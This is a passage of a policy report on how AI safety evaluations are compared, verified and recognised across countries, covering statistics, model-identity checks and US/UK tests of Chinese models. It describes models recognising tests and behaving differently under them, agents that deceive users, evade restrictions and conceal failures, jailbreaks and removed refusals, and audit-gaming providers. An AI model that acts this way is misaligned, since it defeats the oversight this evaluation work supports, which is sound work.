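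If each institute drew its own tasks at random from the same large pool, the results are independent samples. The 95% margin on the gap is then 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 10 percentage points. The true gap could plausibly range from 3 points in the second institute's favour to 17 in the first's. That range includes zero, so the results do not show that the institutes disagree.

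More tasks narrow the margin, but slowly. The two institutes would need about 750 tasks each to bring it down to 5 points. They would miss a real 7-point gap about seven times in ten with 200 tasks each, and about two times in ten with 750. Setting aside practice tasks for tuning leaves fewer for the final score. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70 to 80% of tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. An institute that split 200 tasks this way would have about 50 left for the score, and the margin on a comparison with a similar partner would be about 19 points.

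Freezing the tasks allows a better analysis. If both institutes ran the same 200 tasks, they can compare the results task by task. The tasks that both solved or both failed don't contribute to the gap, which comes entirely from tasks that only one institute's run solved. The same 62% and 55% could come from very different patterns:

| Number of tasks | Results mostly match | Results often differ |
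|---|---|---|
| Solved in both institutes' runs | 107 | 72 |
| Solved only in the first's | 17 | 52 |
| Solved only in the second's | 3 | 38 |
| Solved in neither | 73 | 38 |
| 95% margin on the 7-point gap | About 4 points | About 9 points |

When the results mostly match, the institutes differ on only 20 tasks, and the first records the better result on 17 of them. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split that unevenly less than once in 300 tries, so the two set-ups probably differ in some systematic way. Investigators can look for the cause in the logs of those 20 tasks. Perhaps the second institute's machines lacked a program that the tasks required.

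When the results often differ, the gap could easily be chance, because the 90 tasks with different outcomes split 52 to 38, which is not unusual. Whether differing on 90 of the 200 tasks is a problem depends on how often each institute's own results change from one run to the next. If the first institute runs the tasks again and about 90 outcomes change, the model is erratic and the institutes' set-ups may be equivalent. If its own results hardly change, the two set-ups must differ in ways that cancel out in the total.

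Repeated runs help here in a way they can't with separate samples of tasks. If chance between runs caused all 90 differences, averaging ten runs per task would cut the margin of error from 9 points to about 3. The result would apply only to those 200 tasks, however, because repeating a task shows only how reliably a model solves that task. The margin can also be too narrow if many tasks are variations on one puzzle, since a model will tend to pass or fail them together.

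Even if the institutes find no significant difference, they haven't shown that their results are equivalent. With independent samples of 200 tasks, the range of plausible differences included both zero and 15 points. To claim equivalence, the institutes must agree beforehand on the largest gap that wouldn't matter and show that the whole range falls within that limit. If they chose a limit of 5 points and ran 750 independent tasks each, they would succeed only if their scores were almost identical. To allow for an observed gap of 2 points, they would need a margin of error of 3 points, which takes roughly 2,100 tasks each.

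The right tolerance depends on the decision. A gap of 5 points may not matter to a ministry choosing between models that score 30% and 70%, but it could matter a great deal if a government set a limit at 60%. If institutes could claim agreement whenever they found no significant difference, agreement would be easiest to claim with the smallest tests, because the margin of error is about 30 points when each institute runs 20 tasks.

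## Confirming which model was tested and how long the result holds

Even if two institutes agree on a model's score, a hospital that buys the model later may get a different system under the same name. A certificate describes only the system the testers examined, so a hospital that can't confirm it has the same one has little reason to rely on the result.

### How the tested model and the model in use come apart

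A closed model's name refers to a service whose parts can all change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the parameters, the misuse filters, the serving software and the system instructions, the text a developer puts before every conversation. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

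Even an improvement can make a test result out of date. Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026 with a filter that did not exist when the British institute tested the model's safeguards before launch.

A company may also serve different versions to different countries, types of account or trial groups. An institute testing from Singapore can't assume that a hospital in Jakarta gets the same filters. When the institute uses its special account with the filters off, it is testing a version that no hospital will buy.

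The published file of an open-weight model doesn't change, but the copies people run can differ from it. Hosting companies often compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but can change the model's answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama services examined deviated from the reference parameters.

Users also train models further for their own purposes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews research finding that training on a few hostile examples, or on ordinary harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that trains a model on its own patient notes could therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

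### Four ways to check

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. The institute would compute a hash for every file it tested, including the parameters and any default instructions, and print the hashes in its report. The hospital would run the same program on its own copy and compare the results.

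Comparing hashes of a published model needs no help from the developer. It would also show whether a Chinese developer that gave the institute an early copy later released the same model. Tencent weakened the cyber functions of Hy4 before publishing it, and comparing hashes would reveal that kind of change if it was made after the test. But a mismatch doesn't show how much the model has changed. Customers also can't hash a model that runs on someone else's server. The developer of a closed model could give the institute a hash without revealing the parameters, but outsiders would have to trust that the service was running that file.

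A signed statement from the hardware can provide the missing evidence. It uses the same protected computing environments as a confidential test, in which a chip signs a hash of the program it has loaded. Here the company running the model would also load the parameters, so that the hash covered both the program and the parameters. The hospital would compare this hash with the one in the institute's report. The protected program would also sign each answer, so the hospital would know which configuration produced it.

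*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the safety test in the same kind of environment and publishing the signed result in a public register, where users could check that they were using the audited model.

Any change to the protected configuration produces a different statement, so this is the strongest check on a closed model. But it works only if the developer sets it up, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that the systems for managing the keys at commercial scale don't exist yet. The hospital also has to trust the chipmaker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that a statement from one chip may provide too little information about a model that runs on many. The check also wouldn't cover a filter outside the protected area.

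Testers can also compare samples of a service's answers, looking for patterns across many because any one answer varies by chance. For an open-weight model, they can compare the answers with those from a genuine copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, allows for legitimate differences in settings such as temperature, and counts the answers that still look odd.

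The method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of checks on each of 26 honest services. When a host secretly used another model for 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. A ministry that checked one host every week could expect up to three or four false alarms a year, so it should check again before accusing the host.

For a closed model, the institute can save a sample of answers on the day of the test and compare later answers with it. This can show that something has changed but not what. Providers can cheat with either kind of model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send them to the genuine model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) mentions a technique for training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's telltale answers. The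 checks should therefore use ordinary-looking questions from ordinary accounts.

Finally, the contract could require the developer to log every change and send each entry to the institute. Each entry would give the date, the regions affected and the part that changed. If every entry includes a hash of the previous one, the developer can't alter earlier entries unnoticed. It can still leave a change out, but sampled answers may expose the omission.

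The labels that developers already supply are not a good way to confirm that a model is still the one that was tested. Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent OpenAI the same prompt with the same settings over two months in 2026. They collected 69,600 of the codes that the company returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. The most stable of the six model names they tried was a dated version of GPT-4o, which customers might expect never to change. Its answers came with 37 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of them. OpenAI doesn't say exactly what the code covers, so many of the differences may reflect a change of machine that has no effect on behaviour. Even so, a hospital couldn't use the code to tell whether a model's certificate still applied.

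| Check | Open-weight model on the user's machine | Open-weight model on a host's service | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the parameters | Works without help | The host must supply it, and users must trust it | The developer must supply it, and users must trust it |
| Signed hardware statement | Rarely needed | Needs the host's help | Needs the developer's help |
| Sampled answers | Works, but a hash is simpler | Works without help, using a genuine copy | Can detect changes without help, but not identify them |
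| Version history | The user keeps it | The host must keep it | The developer must keep it |

### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Britain spent years on a similar problem with telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed British security clearance. From 2014 the head of Britain's cyber security agency chaired a board that oversaw it.

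The centre's staff examined Huawei's source code, the instructions that programmers write. British phone companies ran binaries, the machine-readable programs that Huawei built from that code in China. To vouch for the equipment, the centre had to show that the code it had examined produced the programs in use.

The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that Huawei had been sending only a subset of the code and could not get a consistent binary when it built a product repeatedly. Huawei sent all the code again, and the new packages were more complete. After a lot of work on four pilot products, Huawei and HCSEC could reliably rebuild one of them.

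A year later, no British phone company could install even that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks couldn't accommodate. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) blamed Huawei's build process. For example, build machines held leftovers from earlier work, and some tools could produce different programs from the same code. The board could offer only "limited assurance", though the cyber security agency did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

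By the next report, the centre had matched eight builds, but each match was still a special project. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) added that the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four phone companies. The centre could not use foreign analyses, because it had no evidence that Huawei sold the same versions abroad. Huawei later promised matching builds for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

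American sanctions also made the centre's work harder. In 2019 the United States added Huawei's British company to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The centre was part of that company, so it had difficulty getting some testing tools. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the centre moved to a new company in November 2020 because it had no other way to keep operating. Huawei was also replacing American components, which gave the centre new hardware to analyse. The cyber security agency doubted that it could still give enough assurance about some products, and in July 2020 it advised phone companies to stop buying them.

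Much of this applies to AI models. A third-country institute could also lose tools or customers because of a dispute between the developer's government and another. Each regional version of a model would add to the institute's work, as the base stations did for the centre, so the institute should press developers to sell the tested version everywhere. A matching hash would show that a model is the one the institute tested, but not that it is safe. The board said in 2019 that a match between code and program likewise gave no assurance about security.

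Testers of an open-weight AI model, by contrast, can run exactly the same file as the hospital, so they don't need to rebuild anything. But tracing the parameters back to their source would mean repeating the training, which would cost far too much. Testers therefore have to take the developer's account of its training data largely on trust. They also can't read parameters for flaws the way a programmer reads code, so they depend more on watching what the model does.

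AI models can also change faster than phone network equipment. A phone company decides when to install an update, but a developer can change a closed model on its servers overnight. Britain aimed to evaluate every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

### When the model recognises the test

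Even if a hospital uses the same model that the institute tested, the model can behave differently there if it recognised the test. During the test, it might hide an ability or follow its rules more carefully than usual, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also act recklessly because it concludes that nothing in the test is real, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

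*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and agent sessions came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each closed-model family, the newest release did best.

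These figures measure how well models can distinguish test records from real ones when asked, not how often they do so unprompted. Short questions and answers were more common in the test records, and coding was more common in the real ones, so the models may have relied partly on the type of task.

Models themselves sometimes raise the possibility that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Apollo Research tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming and saw it reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports the same general ability in experiments on 37 open models from seven families.

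There is also evidence that this recognition changes behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced the idea that it was being tested. A good score in such a test partly results from the model's belief that it is being tested.

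A model's ability to recognise tests weakens results on loss of control more than results on hacking. A model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model that stays within its permissions may have done so only because it recognised the test.

The institute can make its tests harder for a model to recognise by basing tasks on real work. After testing, it can also show the model records of those tests mixed with records of real use, and publish how well the model tells them apart. With an open-weight model, testers can also weaken the internal signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They would need the developer's help to do this with a closed model.

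### When a result should expire

A certificate should state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, but say that the field has not agreed on how large a change should require a new certificate. The institute could start with these rules and adjust the periods as it learns how quickly results change:

| Event | What happens to the result |
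|---|---|
| The developer changes the parameters | It lapses until the institute repeats the full test |
| The developer changes filters or system instructions | Capability results stand; the institute repeats the safeguard and behaviour tests |
| A host compresses the model | The institute runs a short set of frozen tasks, then the full test if scores move by more than an agreed amount |
| A user trains the model further | The result doesn't cover the new copy until the institute repeats the affected tests |
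| Someone publishes a new attack, or a serious incident occurs | The institute repeats the tests it calls into question |
| No known change | Closed-model results lapse after six months; reassuring open-weight results after a year |

Under the last rule, only reassuring results about an open-weight model expire. If testers show that the model can break into a network, that finding holds for as long as copies exist, because the released file doesn't change. If they fail to make it break in, someone with better tools may succeed next year.

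### One open-weight model, altered by its users

Suppose a Chinese developer gives the institute an early copy of an open-weight model. Unmodified, the model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests. After the testers remove its refusals, it breaks into the simulated network in 30% of attempts. (These figures are invented.) The institute publishes both results, along with the hashes of the original and modified copies. On release day, the public file's hash matches the original copy's, so the refusal result applies to the public model.

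Two months later, a supplier compresses the model to fit a hospital's cheaper machines. The hash no longer matches, as expected. The supplier names the compression program and its settings, and the institute applies them to the original. If the program always turns the same input into the same output, the two compressed files will match. Huawei struggled to provide this kind of repeatable build. The institute then runs its short set of tasks and finds little change, so it adds the new hash to the certificate.

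The hospital then trains its copy on its own patient notes. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a model's safety properties do not automatically pass to altered versions, and its checklist includes comparing the new version with the original. The institute repeats the refusal test, and the altered model refuses only 170 of the 200 requests. If the agreed limit was a fall of 5 percentage points, the certificate can't cover the hospital's copy, because its refusal rate has fallen by 10. The hospital could go back to the earlier version, or add a filter and ask for another test.

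A stranger publishes a copy of the model with the refusals removed, under almost the same name. Its hash doesn't match the certified file's, so the result of 190 refusals doesn't apply to it. The institute doesn't need to test every such copy, because it has already warned that the model has a 30% success rate without refusals. If somebody trains a copy on hacking exercises and credibly claims a much higher success rate, the institute should test that copy and update its warning for the model as a whole. The hospital's certified copy would still refuse as many requests as before, but the ministry would know that attackers had a more capable version.

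## What cross-border evaluations have found so far

American and British government testers have both examined Chinese open-weight models. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 separately and Kimi K3 jointly, so their reports show how far the two institutes agree about the same model.

### How the American centre measures the gap

In April 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) used nine sets of tasks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It mainly compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

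To combine the results, the staff used item response theory, a method that examiners developed for human tests. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A computer then finds the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The centre reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

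The figure in months is the time between the releases of the model being tested and an earlier American model of similar ability. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the earlier model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before.

DeepSeek's own tests suggested a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks in its technical report, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. In the American results, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three sets of competition mathematics and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. It scored much lower than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a software test that the centre wrote and keeps private (44% to 60%), and on unpublished puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (46% to 63%).

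The public questions may have been in DeepSeek's training data, which would raise its scores on those tests alone. The private tests may also happen to suit American models. The ARC puzzles count a little against this second explanation, because a non-profit wrote them rather than the US government, though the non-profit is also American. A badly configured server is less likely to be the cause, since the centre first reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score on its own machines.

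### Where the British and American results agree

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only hacking and describes two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner to expert level. In the second, models attacked simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

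The American centre, CAISI, published its own evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the same month. It tested hacking mainly with 285 security puzzles and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives models 41 real flaws in the engine that runs programs in the Chrome browser. Models score higher for building more powerful attacks. Although the institutes used different tasks, both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

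| Chinese model | Tester | What the test covered | Closest American model | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek itself | Benchmarks of its choice | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | A simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
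| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | A simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes are partners, and the American one ran its agents on the British institute's Inspect platform, so their results confirm each other less strongly than those of two unconnected institutes would. Still, the gap for either model varies more with the question than with the tester's country. The British institute thinks its network results are weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

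A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much better the newer American models are. In the four months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and the British institute counted these among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. GLM-5.2, described as "four months behind", scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, introduced two months before it, scored 57.2%.

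Percentages, by contrast, can make the gap between American and Chinese models look too small. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of several months, especially on easy tests where every good model scores over 90%.

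The choice of comparison model can change the findings on price too. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, the British institute estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek and $12.50 for Opus, about 45 times as much. The American centre compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar performance and prices. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A hospital that would otherwise buy GPT-5.4 mini might save very little.

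### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI issued the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). It never achieved the benchmark's most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models.

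The model did, however, complete the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the rate against a real company could be lower.

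The assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while the American centre's own report of 8 July gives 21.4%. Neither document explains the difference. Taking GLM-5.2's score from one report and Kimi K3's from the other would put Kimi K3 ahead by 11 points instead of 8. Kimi K3 ranks higher either way, and Irregular, a private evaluator, separately reached the same ranking. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rates Kimi K3 as much more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before, though Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in the company's hardest set.

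### Safeguards

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that the American centre sent it, even when testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. But when testers gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without any malicious wording, it attempted all of them. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. The British institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when asked again. The institutes therefore agree that these models will help with an attack if the request looks like ordinary technical work.

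GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. The centre scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A confident but useless answer would have counted against the model, so the result doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

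The test conditions explain some of the difference between the two countries' models. The American models ran with their companies' filters on, as they would for the public, while GLM-5.2 ran without any extra filters, as it would for a user who downloaded it. This is a fair comparison for a hospital that plans to install GLM-5.2 without adding filters. A hospital that added its own might get a better result, but nobody has published a test of this.

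### Tests from China and Israel

Two groups in China test both American and Chinese models. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk report that applied the yellow and red lines from the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The lab judged that no model had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyber attack, but it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Since November 2025, Concordia AI has run a monitoring platform that scores American, Chinese and European models on cyber attack, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

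The Shanghai report's finding on cyberattacks does not contradict the later British and American results, because it concerned models from a year earlier. Concordia AI's ratings are harder to compare with the others because its risk index combines a model's abilities with its safeguards, which the American and British institutes report separately. A strong, well-guarded model can therefore get the same rating as a weaker one that refuses nothing.

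Both Chinese groups look at loss of control, which the American and British reports on these three models leave out. The Shanghai laboratory found that some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line on deception or copying themselves, though most had not. More recent press reports suggest that this risk is now similar in Chinese and American models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. In October, Reuters reported that Chinese agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests.

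In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security tested how well seven AI models find software vulnerabilities, and a Chinese model did best. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company built web applications with 14 planted flaws each and ran each model three times inside its own system of four AI agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3, also Chinese, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, and the other models, from OpenAI, xAI and Google, did worse. The company created the applications for this test, so no model could have trained on them.

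With 14 flaws, the difference between 93% and 86% is a single flaw. The newer Chinese models may also account for part of the result, since neither was in the government studies. The task was also much easier than taking over a browser engine or crossing a network in 32 steps, because A Security gave every model the same 100 leads and asked it to confirm flaws in websites. Its comparison group had no Anthropic models. A bank that wants a cheap tool for checking its own website might reasonably give this test more weight than the government ones.

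### Whether American testers favour American models

CAISI, the American centre, is part of a government that wants to sell American AI abroad, and some choices in its reports support the suspicion of bias. In September 2025, it announced its first results on DeepSeek under a headline about "shortcomings and risks", and counted low adoption among the ways the models lagged. Its test of political answers measures only agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, so it can't detect any other slant in an American model. Still, the test did find a real slant in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, according to CAISI's December 2025 evaluation.

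The joint report on Kimi K3 also doesn't name the top American models whose results it averages, so readers can't check which models the testers chose or rerun the tests on them.

Politicians and commentators cite the results with fewer qualifications than the testers do. Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, presented the Kimi K3 assessment as proof that the United States still led in AI, although the two institutes had called it preliminary. An article in Just Security argues for restricting Chinese models, citing a DeepSeek model's compliance with every request the centre made for help with hacking and scams.

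The centre's methods are a partial answer. It committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It used the settings that Chinese developers recommend. It also used a prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt.

The centre has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%. The centre said in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost, but reported in 2026 that the new one was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent.

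A high score on hacking tests shows that a model is capable, but also that it would be more dangerous in the wrong hands. The centre turned off the American companies' outer filters for its capability tests, which can only have raised the American scores. British testers have also publicly ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models they had tested on cyber tasks, and reported that it was the second model to complete one of their simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

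The British results support the American centre's ranking on hacking, but they cover only hacking, so they provide no check on its figures for general ability. The evidence does not suggest that the centre falsified any scores. Any bias is more likely to lie in what it chooses to measure. Choosing the tests in advance doesn't remove that problem, because the selection itself can favour one side. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check the result that most clearly separates DeepSeek from its American rivals.

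A third-country institute could rerun the public part of the American tests on GLM-5.2 and let Chinese specialists add tests. If the added tests narrowed the gap, that would show that its size depends on the subject tested, as DeepSeek's mathematics scores already suggest. The effect on policy may be modest. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, and argues that American decisions depend more on perceived threats than on evaluation results.

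### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

Government tests matter more for Chinese models because their developers publish little about safety themselves. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, an October 2026 Reuters story in The Indian Express, reported a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine had results available by launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure.

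A result counted only if it concerned a named model and covered a topic such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. General statements about safety did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says it carries out safety evaluations and attack tests, but Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) points out that this statement can't be tied to a result for a particular model.

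The count covers only published testing. As Baptista makes clear in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, the companies may have tested many of the other models privately. Chinese services also have to meet content rules before launch, and a company can satisfy the regulator without publishing its results.

The percentage also depends on how SemiAnalysis counted. It included 116 research models along with 741 meant for products, and it did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its largest model, published the results and then released seven smaller versions without separate reports would score one in eight. SemiAnalysis warned against using these percentages to rank companies, because companies name and divide their releases differently.

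The count also doesn't show that American companies do better, because SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but nobody knows what percentage of all their models released since 2021, including small, old and experimental ones, have such reports.

The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests of all three of the most serious risks, namely cyber attack, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding is more useful to a foreign ministry because it does not depend on how many minor versions a company releases. It also fits the American report on GLM-5.2, which notes that Z.ai published no results for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

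### What testers can do without the developer

The published studies show that an institute can learn a good deal from downloaded parameters. The American centre ran GLM-5.2 on rented chips, without using the developer's service, and measured its abilities, refusals and resistance to hijacking. It matched the compressed version of the model that Z.ai appeared to offer its customers. It also tested the political answers of earlier models without using the developer's service. A third-country institute with enough chips could do the same.

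The American half of the comparison is harder to reproduce because the centre tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with outer filters off, which requires the developers' cooperation. An institute without an agreement could test only the filtered public versions. It could instead use the published American scores as its reference, but only if it closely matched the tasks, tools and token limits. Even then, scores may differ by a few points, as the two for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench did.

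Outside testers can't check some of a developer's claims. Moonshot says removing data about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training cut the model's score on an internal test from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. To confirm that, testers would need the unpublished version trained with the hacking data, and preferably the internal test.

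The American and British studies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also leave several important questions unanswered:

- **Maximum ability.** The American centre did not remove the refusals built into the models, and the British institute did not tune its set-up for the Chinese ones. Both may have underestimated what a determined attacker could get from them.
- **Human uplift.** Every hacking score is for a model working alone.
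- **Loss of control.** The studies did not measure whether a model resists shutdown, leaves its test environment or hides its abilities.
- **Hospital and bank use.** No test covered invented details in patient records, for instance, or reliability in the languages of a smaller country.

Whether models have hidden behaviours is also unanswered, and this question worries American legislators most. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners found that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Testers who have a model's parameters can search for backdoors, but finding none can't prove that the model has none, whether it is Chinese or American.

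## Getting results accepted by other governments

The institute's reports save other governments money only if those governments use them instead of repeating the tests. Recognition is one authority's decision to rely on a test or certificate produced under another authority, and how much it commits a government to do varies widely.

Suppose the institute in Singapore finds that a Chinese open-weight model, with its refusals removed, breaks into a simulated network in 30% of attempts. A bank regulator in a neighbouring country could recognise the institute's work to any of four degrees.

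| Degree | What the regulator does | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reads the report with other evidence, and repeats the test if it wants to | Nothing in advance |
| Test data | Uses the 30% in its own risk assessment without repeating the test | The method and the institute's work |
| Certificate | Accepts the institute's finding that the model meets a standard | Also the standard and the institute's judgement |
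| Equivalence | Admits any model that complies with Singapore's rules, without applying its own | Singapore's whole system, including enforcement |

A regulator can use a test report as information as long as its staff can tell a good test from a bad one. Governments that accept each other's test data have to agree on a method and on who checks the laboratories. If they also accept each other's certificates, they need a shared pass mark, which the institute's first standard, on cyber attack and loss of control, does not have.

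Equivalence is rare in any field. The European Union grants something like it when it lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it considers adequate. For AI, Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries' regulation of AI companies, but no government has adopted the proposal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews it along with many others.

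### Four older systems

Governments have long relied on one another's tests of products other than AI models. The United States takes part in all four systems below, and China in two.

| System | China takes part? | What members accept | What states keep for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accreditation | Yes | Results from accredited laboratories | The choice of which accreditors their regulators trust |
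| IECEE, for electrical products | Yes | Test reports and certificates | National variations and national safety marks |
| Common Criteria, for security products | No | Certificates, up to a fixed depth of testing | Deeper testing and decisions about classified systems |
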